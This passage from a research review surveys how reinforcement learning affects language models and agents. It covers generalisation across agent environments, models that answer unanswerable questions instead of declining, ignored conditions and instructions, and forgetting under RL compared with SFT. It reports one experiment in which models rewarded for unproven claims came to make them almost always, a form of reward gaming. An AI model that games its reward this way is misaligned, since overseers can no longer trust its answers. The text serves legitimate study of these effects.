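The team acknowledges that four environments are too few to establish two causes. The measure of planning complexity also depends heavily on how often the model fails. The starting model succeeded on Sokoban 14% of the time, and at that rate failures alone would contribute 43 of the 44 steps. A high figure may therefore mean that a task is hard for this model, even if its solutions are short.

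Scale and variety may matter too. In the Surge AI study *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office-style tasks, first by SFT and then by RL. The model improved by 2.8 to 9.6 points on all five outside benchmarks they report, including two on software engineering, which the training tasks did not cover. This was not narrow training, since the tasks spanned 27 categories. RL's contribution also cannot be separated from SFT's, because the study had only a single run of both stages.

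### Adding irrelevant detail

In half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues made the environment richer by inserting irrelevant text into what the agent read. An ALFWorld kitchen might gain a cracked bowl or a dusty fork, and a WebShop page might gain advertisements. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

With the extra text, 11 of 15 scores in untrained environments were higher than after ordinary RL, three were lower and one was unchanged. The largest improvement was for the Sokoban agent without the warm-up, whose WebShop score rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. But only one of the 15 scores exceeded the starting model's, so the extra text mostly made the declines smaller. In the training environment, the gain from RL changed little, by between −4 and +4 points.

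This is good evidence that richer states can reduce the loss of performance in other environments, because the team changed only the text. But the same method could be harmful in the apple case. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on whether objects are "dirty", "rusty" or "sticky" could learn to pay less attention to such descriptions, including "poisonous". Liu and colleagues did not test this.

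### Warm-up and written reasoning

The supervised warm-up protected the environments it included and left the other one more exposed, as these success rates (%) before and after RL show:

| RL training | Tested in | In the warm-up? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
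| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop examples in the warm-up included failed attempts, so exposure to an environment alone may be enough to protect performance in it. The Sokoban score fell only during the RL that followed the warm-up, although Liu and colleagues warn that a warm-up risks erasing abilities it does not cover. No one checked whether a different prompt or brief retraining would restore the score.

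In the first row, a model that had learned WebShop from 20 steps of RL lost more than half its WebShop success rate when it then trained on Sokoban. The fully trained WebShop agents in the earlier study lost almost nothing when they moved to another environment. Perhaps a skill resists later training only once reward has reinforced it for long enough, though the two studies also used different models.

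Written reasoning seemed to matter even more. When agents acted without reasoning first, in both training and testing, most scores in untrained environments were lower. When the model with the warm-up was trained on ALFWorld, its WebShop success rate was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. However, agents often did not need reasoning to earn the training reward. The Sokoban agent with the warm-up gained 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 with it.

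Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning preserves skills by making the agent less likely to settle on shallow rules. But they don't report how the starting model scores without reasoning. If it also scored about 1% in WebShop, RL would not have made it worse there. For the robot, one could test the starting model and the trained model on poisonous apples, each with and without reasoning. If the trained model made more unsafe deliveries than the starting model only when acting without reasoning, that would suggest it still has the knowledge but needs to write out its reasoning to use it.

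### When training breaks the trained skill

RL can also make an agent worse in the environment it trains on if each update is too large. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to operate simple web pages in the MiniWoB benchmark. The model had already learned the tasks through SFT. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, along with the KL penalty and other settings across 18 runs, and tested each agent on 55 episodes from 11 tasks.

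| Learning rate | KL penalty (β) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 49.1% |
| 0.000003 | 0 | 52.7% |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.00002 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.00002 | 0.05 | 49.1% |

The small rise in the second row could be due to chance. None of the 18 runs clearly improved on SFT, partly because GRPO learns from sampled attempts, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. On these tasks, sampling succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time, less often than always picking the most probable token. On ten other tasks where sampling did better, the same method raised success from 20% to 42%.

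The damaged agents failed mostly by producing output that the program could not read as an action, which happened in 63% of episodes at the middle learning rate and 98% at the highest. This differs from the apple case, which requires a robot that is still good at fetching. A household robot that failed as these agents did would not fetch any apple, good or poisonous.

Gan and colleagues also tried to locate the damage by restoring parts of the starting model in the trained one. They measured success on tasks that the SFT model solved 20% to 80% of the time. Training at the middle learning rate had reduced the success rate on these tasks to 11%. Restoring the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, raised it to 37%, and restoring the other main processing layers raised it to 40%. Restoring the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token on its own, raised it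 only to 14%, even though training had changed the embeddings more than any other part. At the highest learning rate, restoring any single part was not enough.

Large movements in a model's vectors need not cause the failures that accompany them, which is a reason for caution about the word-vector plot from *Zork I* that Gruppi and colleagues offered as evidence of semantic degeneration. In the run with the KL penalty, the weights moved further than in any other run, yet the model succeeded and failed on exactly the same 55 episodes as the SFT model.

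### Ignoring a renamed action

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) reports the closest parallel to the apple case. It renamed the action "click" to "press" for agents trained on recorded WebShop sessions. The prompt listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions, but an agent kept issuing "click". Agents trained this way often continued even after being told explicitly that the action was invalid. Models without this training almost never used the old names.

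Here training seems to have made agents ignore words they were shown that untrained models followed. This differs from the synonym test by Carta and colleagues, in which the starting model did even worse than the trained one. But these agents were trained by SFT, and RL may not produce such a strong habit. The ignored words were also part of the interface, so an agent could keep typing "click" and still avoid a product described as dangerous.

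Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found a similar weakness in agents that call software functions. Renaming actions or changing the notation reduced a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. Their remedy, tested with both SFT and RL, replaces action names with meaningless identifiers, shows the agent each example in two interfaces, and penalises the KL divergence between its choices in the two. This recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original interface.

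## Does reward for correct answers make models overlook that a question has no answer?

Reward for correct answers makes models less likely to say that a question has no answer, at least when every question in training has one. Deleting a number from a maths problem should change what the model does, just as the word "poisonous" should in the apple case. But training only on solvable problems never rewards a model for checking whether a problem is solvable or for answering "I don't know".

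### Maths problems with a piece missing

The clearest evidence comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tested the same models before and after RL, which isolates its effect. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of the problems in DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems, unanswerable. It could either delete a key fact, make a fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned or remove the question. One problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became a problem about subsets of "some positive integers".

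Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of o3-mini's changes had worked. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so even experts can find it hard to tell whether such a problem has an answer.

The team trained four models with PPO, using prompts with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On solvable problems, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". After training on solvable problems alone, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before RL and 8% after it. The other three models refused 1% of the time or less after RL.

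The models' average refusal rates were only between 0 and 20% at the start of training, so the rates could not fall far. The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that wrote "not enough information" counted as having answered. Part of the fall in refusals could therefore come from models wording their refusals differently.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows refusal rates after RL with and without this change.

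| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% |

The factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", were unrelated to the training problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that refused anything other than maths would have scored just as well. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models refused these questions more often than the kind of problem they had trained on, which is a reason to suspect that they were simply refusing unfamiliar questions.

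The maths results are more convincing, because the same models still answered solvable maths problems. Across five test sets, their accuracy was on average just under 3 points lower than after ordinary RL. The largest losses were 7 to 10 points, on a set of only 40 problems.

The right share of unanswerable problems in the training data depended on the model. Replacing 1% of the data with unanswerable problems made little difference, and the smallest model needed 30% before it refused reliably. At a 50% share, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

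### Training on only one of two similar cases

Another experiment resembles the apple calculation even more closely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave models short Python functions, half of which contained a bug. Each buggy function differed from the correct version in one place, such as "n − 2" instead of "n − 1". The model had to either answer "correct" or answer "buggy" and give an input that made the function fail.

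In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on buggy functions alone. Before RL, it called 80% of correct functions correct. After 30 steps, it called none correct. The model had learned in earlier SFT to begin each answer with its verdict, so it did not write out any reasoning about the function first. A model that reasons before it answers might better distinguish correct functions from buggy ones.

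Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how far an update on one kind of example moves the verdict on the other, using a logic task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Changing one term in one rule turned a statement that followed into one that didn't. Before RL, an update on one kind of problem moved the verdict on the other kind about as much (1.03 times) as an update on that other kind would have. In the apple calculation, this corresponds to the whole rise carrying over from "apple" to "poisonous apple".

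In some runs on the logic task, models received too much reward for claiming without proof that a statement followed, and they came to claim this almost every time. The researchers had trained a probe before RL, and they applied it to ten of these models. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. However, its scores for statements that didn't follow had shifted so far that its original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them.

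This pattern is consistent with outweighed knowledge, because the difference between the two kinds of problem remained despite a general push towards one verdict. But unlike the apple case, these runs rewarded wrong answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a penalty for wrong answers, which can encourage a model to admit ignorance. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. A model that is right with probability p can expect

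p − λ(1 − p)

from answering, so answering pays only if λ is less than p/(1 − p). They trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems, which it got right 70% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy rose during training. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although all of them had answers.

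### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often recognise that a problem lacks information and still give an answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, 2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, on average by the second step of its reasoning, but it declined to answer in only 16.5%. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

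DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt more often when a problem was missing a number. It used words such as "perhaps" and "might" about 45 times per response on the altered problems, compared with about four times on the originals, although its responses were less than three times as long. The missing number clearly affected its reasoning, so its failure to decline to answer looks more like a case of knowledge being unused or outweighed than of knowledge being lost.

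However, Fan and colleagues compared different models, so they did not isolate RL as the cause. Five models without reasoning training declined to answer 44% to 55% of the altered problems. Among reasoning models, o1 declined 56% and o3-mini only 24%. Their one training experiment used SFT. After fine-tuning on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined less often.

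*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the opposite was true of the instruction-tuned versions. The team attributes this difference to reasoning training, but such training can include SFT as well as RL, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL either.

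The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore used GRPO with a reward that penalised further reasoning once a model had determined whether information was missing. This improved the models' performance on unanswerable questions by 14.7% on average and made their reasoning 44% shorter.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL can help when training includes problems with missing information. After ordinary GRPO on such data, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined 63.6% of unanswerable problems, up from 21.1%. But it noticed that information was missing in 77.8% of them, so it answered about 14% of all unanswerable problems despite noticing.

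To close this gap, the team trained models to write down whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Models earned a point for acting on this judgement and lost one for declining a solvable problem. After training, they declined nearly all the problems they had recognised as unanswerable.

A model can learn to say that information is missing without knowing what is missing. To address this, *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a partial reward for declining to answer and a further 0.7 for correctly naming the missing information.

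All three reward schemes used RL, so the damage Shi and colleagues found comes from what the reward covered, not from RL itself.

### Familiar solutions that override a condition

In other tests, the question includes the crucial information, but that information conflicts with a familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 84 altered maths problems and 80 variants of well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model treated the pair as only temporarily infertile and gave the growing Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle.

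The team used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the altered condition into account. The table shows how often these paragraphs did so on the puzzles, and how often the final answer was right. In each cell, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with reasoning.

| Model | Condition taken into account | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
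| Qwen3-32B | 84%, 96% | 68%, 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86%, 97% | 65%, 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89%, 80% | 73%, 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94%, 94% | 66%, 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80%, 97% | 54%, 51% |

The two Qwen3 models took the condition into account more often when they reasoned, yet gave far fewer correct answers. This suggests that they understood the condition and then abandoned it. But the judge only checked whether the reasoning resembled part of the correct solution, which is a loose measure of understanding. At least one reference answer in the maths problems is also wrong, because it gives x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator, x² − 1, is then zero.

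Switching a model's reasoning on doesn't show what RL did to it. Jang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with models that various teams had produced by RL. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was trained with PPO and a simple reward for correct answers. On one set of altered maths problems, it scored 43% and the Qwen model scored 51%. On the other set, it scored 41% and the Qwen model scored 38%. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, and the RL-trained models differed in their data and methods. Jang and colleagues say they did not identify which part of RL causes the rigidity.

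Ignoring details that don't matter is a different skill. In *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, Tian, Blaschko and colleagues (2025) trained four models with GRPO and added two kinds of distraction to test problems. One was irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather in a problem about buying beer. The other was extra symbols and values that looked like part of the problem.

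The extra symbols lowered all eight scores (four models on two datasets) by 0.4 to 9 points. Irrelevant text usually did little harm, though it cut the accuracy of Mistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, from 75% to 66% on one dataset. The researchers did not test the models on the distracting problems before RL, so the weakness may predate it.

### Instructions that don't affect the reward

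Models can also ignore instructions about how to write an answer when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added such instructions, for example to avoid commas or write in Chinese, to 420 maths prompts. They isolated the effect of RL, which their tests of 23 existing models could not do, by training four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The table shows the number of prompts, out of 420, on which each model followed every instruction.

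| Model | Before RL | After RL | After RL with a small reward for marking its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 33 | 33 |

RL clearly hurt only Qwen2.5-7B, since the other declines are small enough to be due to chance. The models also followed few instructions before RL, so their scores could not fall much.

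The length of the reasoning seems to matter. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by RL with different limits on the length of its output. Its success at following instructions rose from 17% to 19% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14% with a limit of about 8,000. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer.

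To test this idea, they repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them on 59% of prompts, up from 44%, although its maths accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. Repeating an instruction doesn't explain what its words mean, so the model must have understood some of the instructions it had been ignoring.

### What newer tests have found

Results from 2026 tests are mixed. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets. The models Gu and colleagues tested declined only 19% to 41% of such questions, but some of those models were older, such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

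Stronger models do much better in at least one setting. *HalluWorld* (2026) measured how often models made false claims about a simulated grid world. On questions about uncertainty, GPT-5.5 made false claims at most 0.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at most 1.3%, and more reasoning made little difference. But on questions about cause and effect, Claude's rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% with the most reasoning, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25%. *HalluWorld* varied the amount of reasoning within the same models, so these results don't isolate the effect of RL.

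Reasoning can also help with altered problems, in contrast to the puzzle results from 2025. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one condition in each of several scientific problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Turning reasoning on reduced the harm from these changes for every model but didn't remove it. In one case, seven of nine set-ups gave the same wrong answer that the researchers had predicted the usual method would produce.

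Everyday questions can expose the same weakness. A person who wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash has to drive it there, but models often recommend walking because the distance is short. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged only 40% on questions with a hidden physical constraint. The paper attributes such failures to models not using knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) collects similar questions, such as one about carrying water in a slotted spoon. Its designers selected questions that models got wrong, so its results don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

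## How much general ability does reinforcement learning cost, compared with supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly, and in most direct comparisons it does so less than supervised fine-tuning. This is the main evidence against a catastrophic loss of understanding. However, work from 2026 has found that gentler supervised fine-tuning also preserves most abilities, and that reinforcement learning can badly damage narrow abilities while average scores hardly change.

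### Scores on earlier abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, and they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot model, to pick up a can in simulation. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure the loss of earlier abilities, they tested the language models on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, pronoun resolution, popular misconceptions, following instructions and writing code, and they tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

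A method can appear to forget less because it has learned less. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, kept only those close to the best trade-off between performance on the new task and on the old ones. With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old tasks. Model size made no difference to this trade-off when the team repeated SFT on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

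Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on the other two tasks, competition maths and two sets of safety prompts. The SFT examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the RL algorithm was GRPO. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

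| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
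| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A test of open-ended conversation scored the same models by how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's. Llama's score fell from 41.6% to 0 after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. A score of exactly zero seems more likely to come from answering every message in the wrong format than from losing all knowledge.

### Why RL may settle on a nearby solution

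Many tasks have more than one right answer, and the choice among them affects how far training moves the model from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.2 and wrong answers 0.4. If RL only removes the wrong answers, the correct ones end up at 0.67 and 0.33, and the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If every SFT example gives the less likely correct answer, the model learns to give it every time, and the divergence is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Both models are always right, but the SFT model's divergence is about three times as large.

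Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, RL converges to the always-correct policy that is closest to the starting model in this sense. Their proof splits each update into two steps. The first discards the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which gives the closest distribution that is always right. The second fits the model to that distribution. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's razor. Real neural networks don't meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee the result for any particular model.

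To test whether distance explains forgetting, the team used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, with any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forgetting followed the KL divergence on the digit task, whichever training method they used. A curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while various measures of change in the weights or internal states explained 34% to 58%. The divergence in the other direction, which the theorem concerns, explained 93%. In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%.

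If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, SFT on examples that keep the model close should cause as little forgetting as RL. In the digit task, the team calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

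On the chemistry task, they also tested the effect of on-policy data separately from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from both right and wrong answers from another source behaved like SFT. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from on-policy data.

The team also checked whether random Wikipedia paragraphs that had similar internal states in the starting model still had similar states after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. If RL had broadly scrambled relations of meaning, as the *Zork I* word-vector plot seemed to suggest, its score should have been much lower. But the measure compares whole paragraphs, so the representation of a single word could shift without changing the score much.

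*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain how SFT could impair semantic understanding even when every example is correct. The examples teach a preferred style as well as the right category, and fitting the style can move the boundary between categories. RL that rewards all correct wordings equally does not favor any one style, so in this model it does not move the boundary.

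### Two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data differently. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to anything in the examples, so the model spreads its probability to cover them. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises a model for producing outputs that are rare in the target. The model can therefore settle on one peak of the target and ignore the rest, which is called mode-seeking. Mode-seeking seems likely to make RL forget more than SFT, since a model could abandon its old peak for a new one.

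The team simulated this with bell curves. When the model had a single peak, centered on the old knowledge, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. By the time each method's overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, RL had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge and SFT had lost 0.64.

They then gave the model two probability peaks, one on the old knowledge and a smaller one somewhat short of the new task. RL moved the smaller peak onto the new task and left the large one nearly intact. SFT shifted probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. With a lower learning rate, SFT did not reach the new task at all. RL also began to cause forgetting when the team moved the new task further away.

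The two-peak case is probably the better comparison, because a language model can produce many kinds of output. It fits Countdown well, since solving number puzzles need not interfere with refusing harmful requests. It fits the apple example less well, because taking a good apple and leaving a poisonous one are opposite responses to nearly the same scene.

The team also tested whether other features of RL could explain why it causes less forgetting. Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off between gain and loss about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The team then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't calculate advantages. The models learned less but still forgot little, apart from a 7.7-point drop when Llama was trained to follow instructions. The remaining possible explanation was on-policy data. Models trained by SFT on answers sampled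 once from the starting model forgot a great deal, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the loss.

### Does distance from the starting model explain everything?

The link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in these experiments than in the digit task. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across methods and tasks in their smaller models. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on general knowledge, SFT on the larger model's answers produced three times the KL divergence of SFT on its own initial answers (9.2 against 3.0), but a smaller loss (11.9 points against 14.0). In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far by another measure. The one trained by SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, and the one trained on its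 own outputs with a teacher's guidance retained 95%.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained it on science questions, then searched for the attention heads (the separate units within its attention layers) that its answers depended on. To find them, they replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered question, such as one with a different molecule, and checked whether the answer changed.

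The starting model used 297 attention heads for this, about half of its total. The SFT model still used 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model still used 68%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that KL predicts forgetting, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues calculated KL on the benchmarks of earlier abilities, while the prediction uses KL on the new task. They also began RL from the SFT model, so the RL figures reflect both kinds of training. They identified the heads using chemistry questions, so the surviving heads may not be the ones that common sense or instruction following depends on. The study gives a reason to look beyond output probabilities, but it covers a single model and doesn't establish that preserving heads prevents forgetting.

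### Gentler supervised training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from too high a learning rate. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that RL causes less forgetting because it trains on on-policy data. Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, but these can badly damage other abilities for a tiny gain on that task. On a tool-use task, one SFT setting scored 1 point lower than another on the new task but 9 points higher on old abilities.

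They then returned to the worst SFT result in the table above, where Llama lost 38.5 points after training on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the starting model's own answers, but the model learned too little, even with more passes through the data. The examples or the batch size may partly explain the difference, since smaller batches give a model more updates per pass.

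Careless tuning is a less convincing explanation for the gap between RL and SFT in RL's Razor, because Shenfeld and colleagues searched over five SFT learning rates and kept only the best trade-offs. The gap was also largest in maths, which was not among Joshi and colleagues' three main tasks.

On one of those tasks, answering bar exam questions, on-policy data did seem to help. SFT tuned for both learning and retention gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. In the on-policy method, the model writes its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. This method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, but it also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

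Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of on-policy data more cleanly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the student, to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a method called distillation. They compared training on text written by the student with training on text written by the teacher, keeping everything else the same, and found little difference. Average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high.

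However, on-policy data could protect a model's general ability in RL but not in distillation. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher at every token, even when the student generates the text, whereas a reward only selects among answers that the student already produces.

These results suggest that RL's advantage comes partly from its smaller updates. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer, and suggested that the outcome might reverse if RL made the larger changes. RL can be destructive when its updates are large. The web-page agents described earlier lost even the skill they were training on when the learning rate was too high.

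### What released models lost, item by item

Controlled experiments do not show what happens in the long, mixed training that developers use. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 released models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 benchmarks covering about 100 subjects. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, and separately those that went from wrong to right. They did this instead of relying on average scores because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

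Some of these changes come from guessing on multiple-choice questions. If a model's accuracy is a before training and b after it, and each question has k options, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is about

(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions rises from 70% to 75%, while 12% of the questions go from right to wrong. Luck accounts for 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5% of the questions, so the model has forgotten the answers to 9.5% even though its average has improved. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that half-knows an answer may also get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and the correction doesn't fully remove such changes.

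The table summarises the results. A loss or gain is low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above that.

| Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate in all subjects | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, especially in maths |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, moderate in general knowledge, high in culture | Moderate to high in maths and logic |
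| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except in maths |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varied | Varied |

The losses in culture and general knowledge do not amount to a general collapse, but they would be easy to miss in an average that also includes large gains in maths. Unlike the controlled comparisons, the study found that RL and SFT behaved similarly, and it reports them together. Released models differ in data, length of training and much else, so this finding is weak evidence about the two methods themselves. It does suggest that RL does not guarantee low forgetting in practice.

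Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which developers had trained with GRPO, no longer correctly answered a substantial share of questions in many subjects. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that it often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Other models, trained on code, answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. The team explicitly notes that a model may therefore still know the material in questions it now gets wrong.

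They also tried to undo losses by merging, or averaging the model's weights from before and after training. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and a reasoning model called OpenThinker3 perform much worse. Merging slightly improved an older OpenThinker model overall, but moderate forgetting remained. Other researchers have had more success with merging, often combining eight or more models rather than two. The two sets of weights may also have been too different to average well.

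### RL after supervised training

Developers often run SFT first and RL second, and RL can restore some of the general ability lost during SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama and Qwen models on several tasks, including a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. This test resembles the apple case more than most benchmarks do, because the model must respond differently to a familiar symbol.

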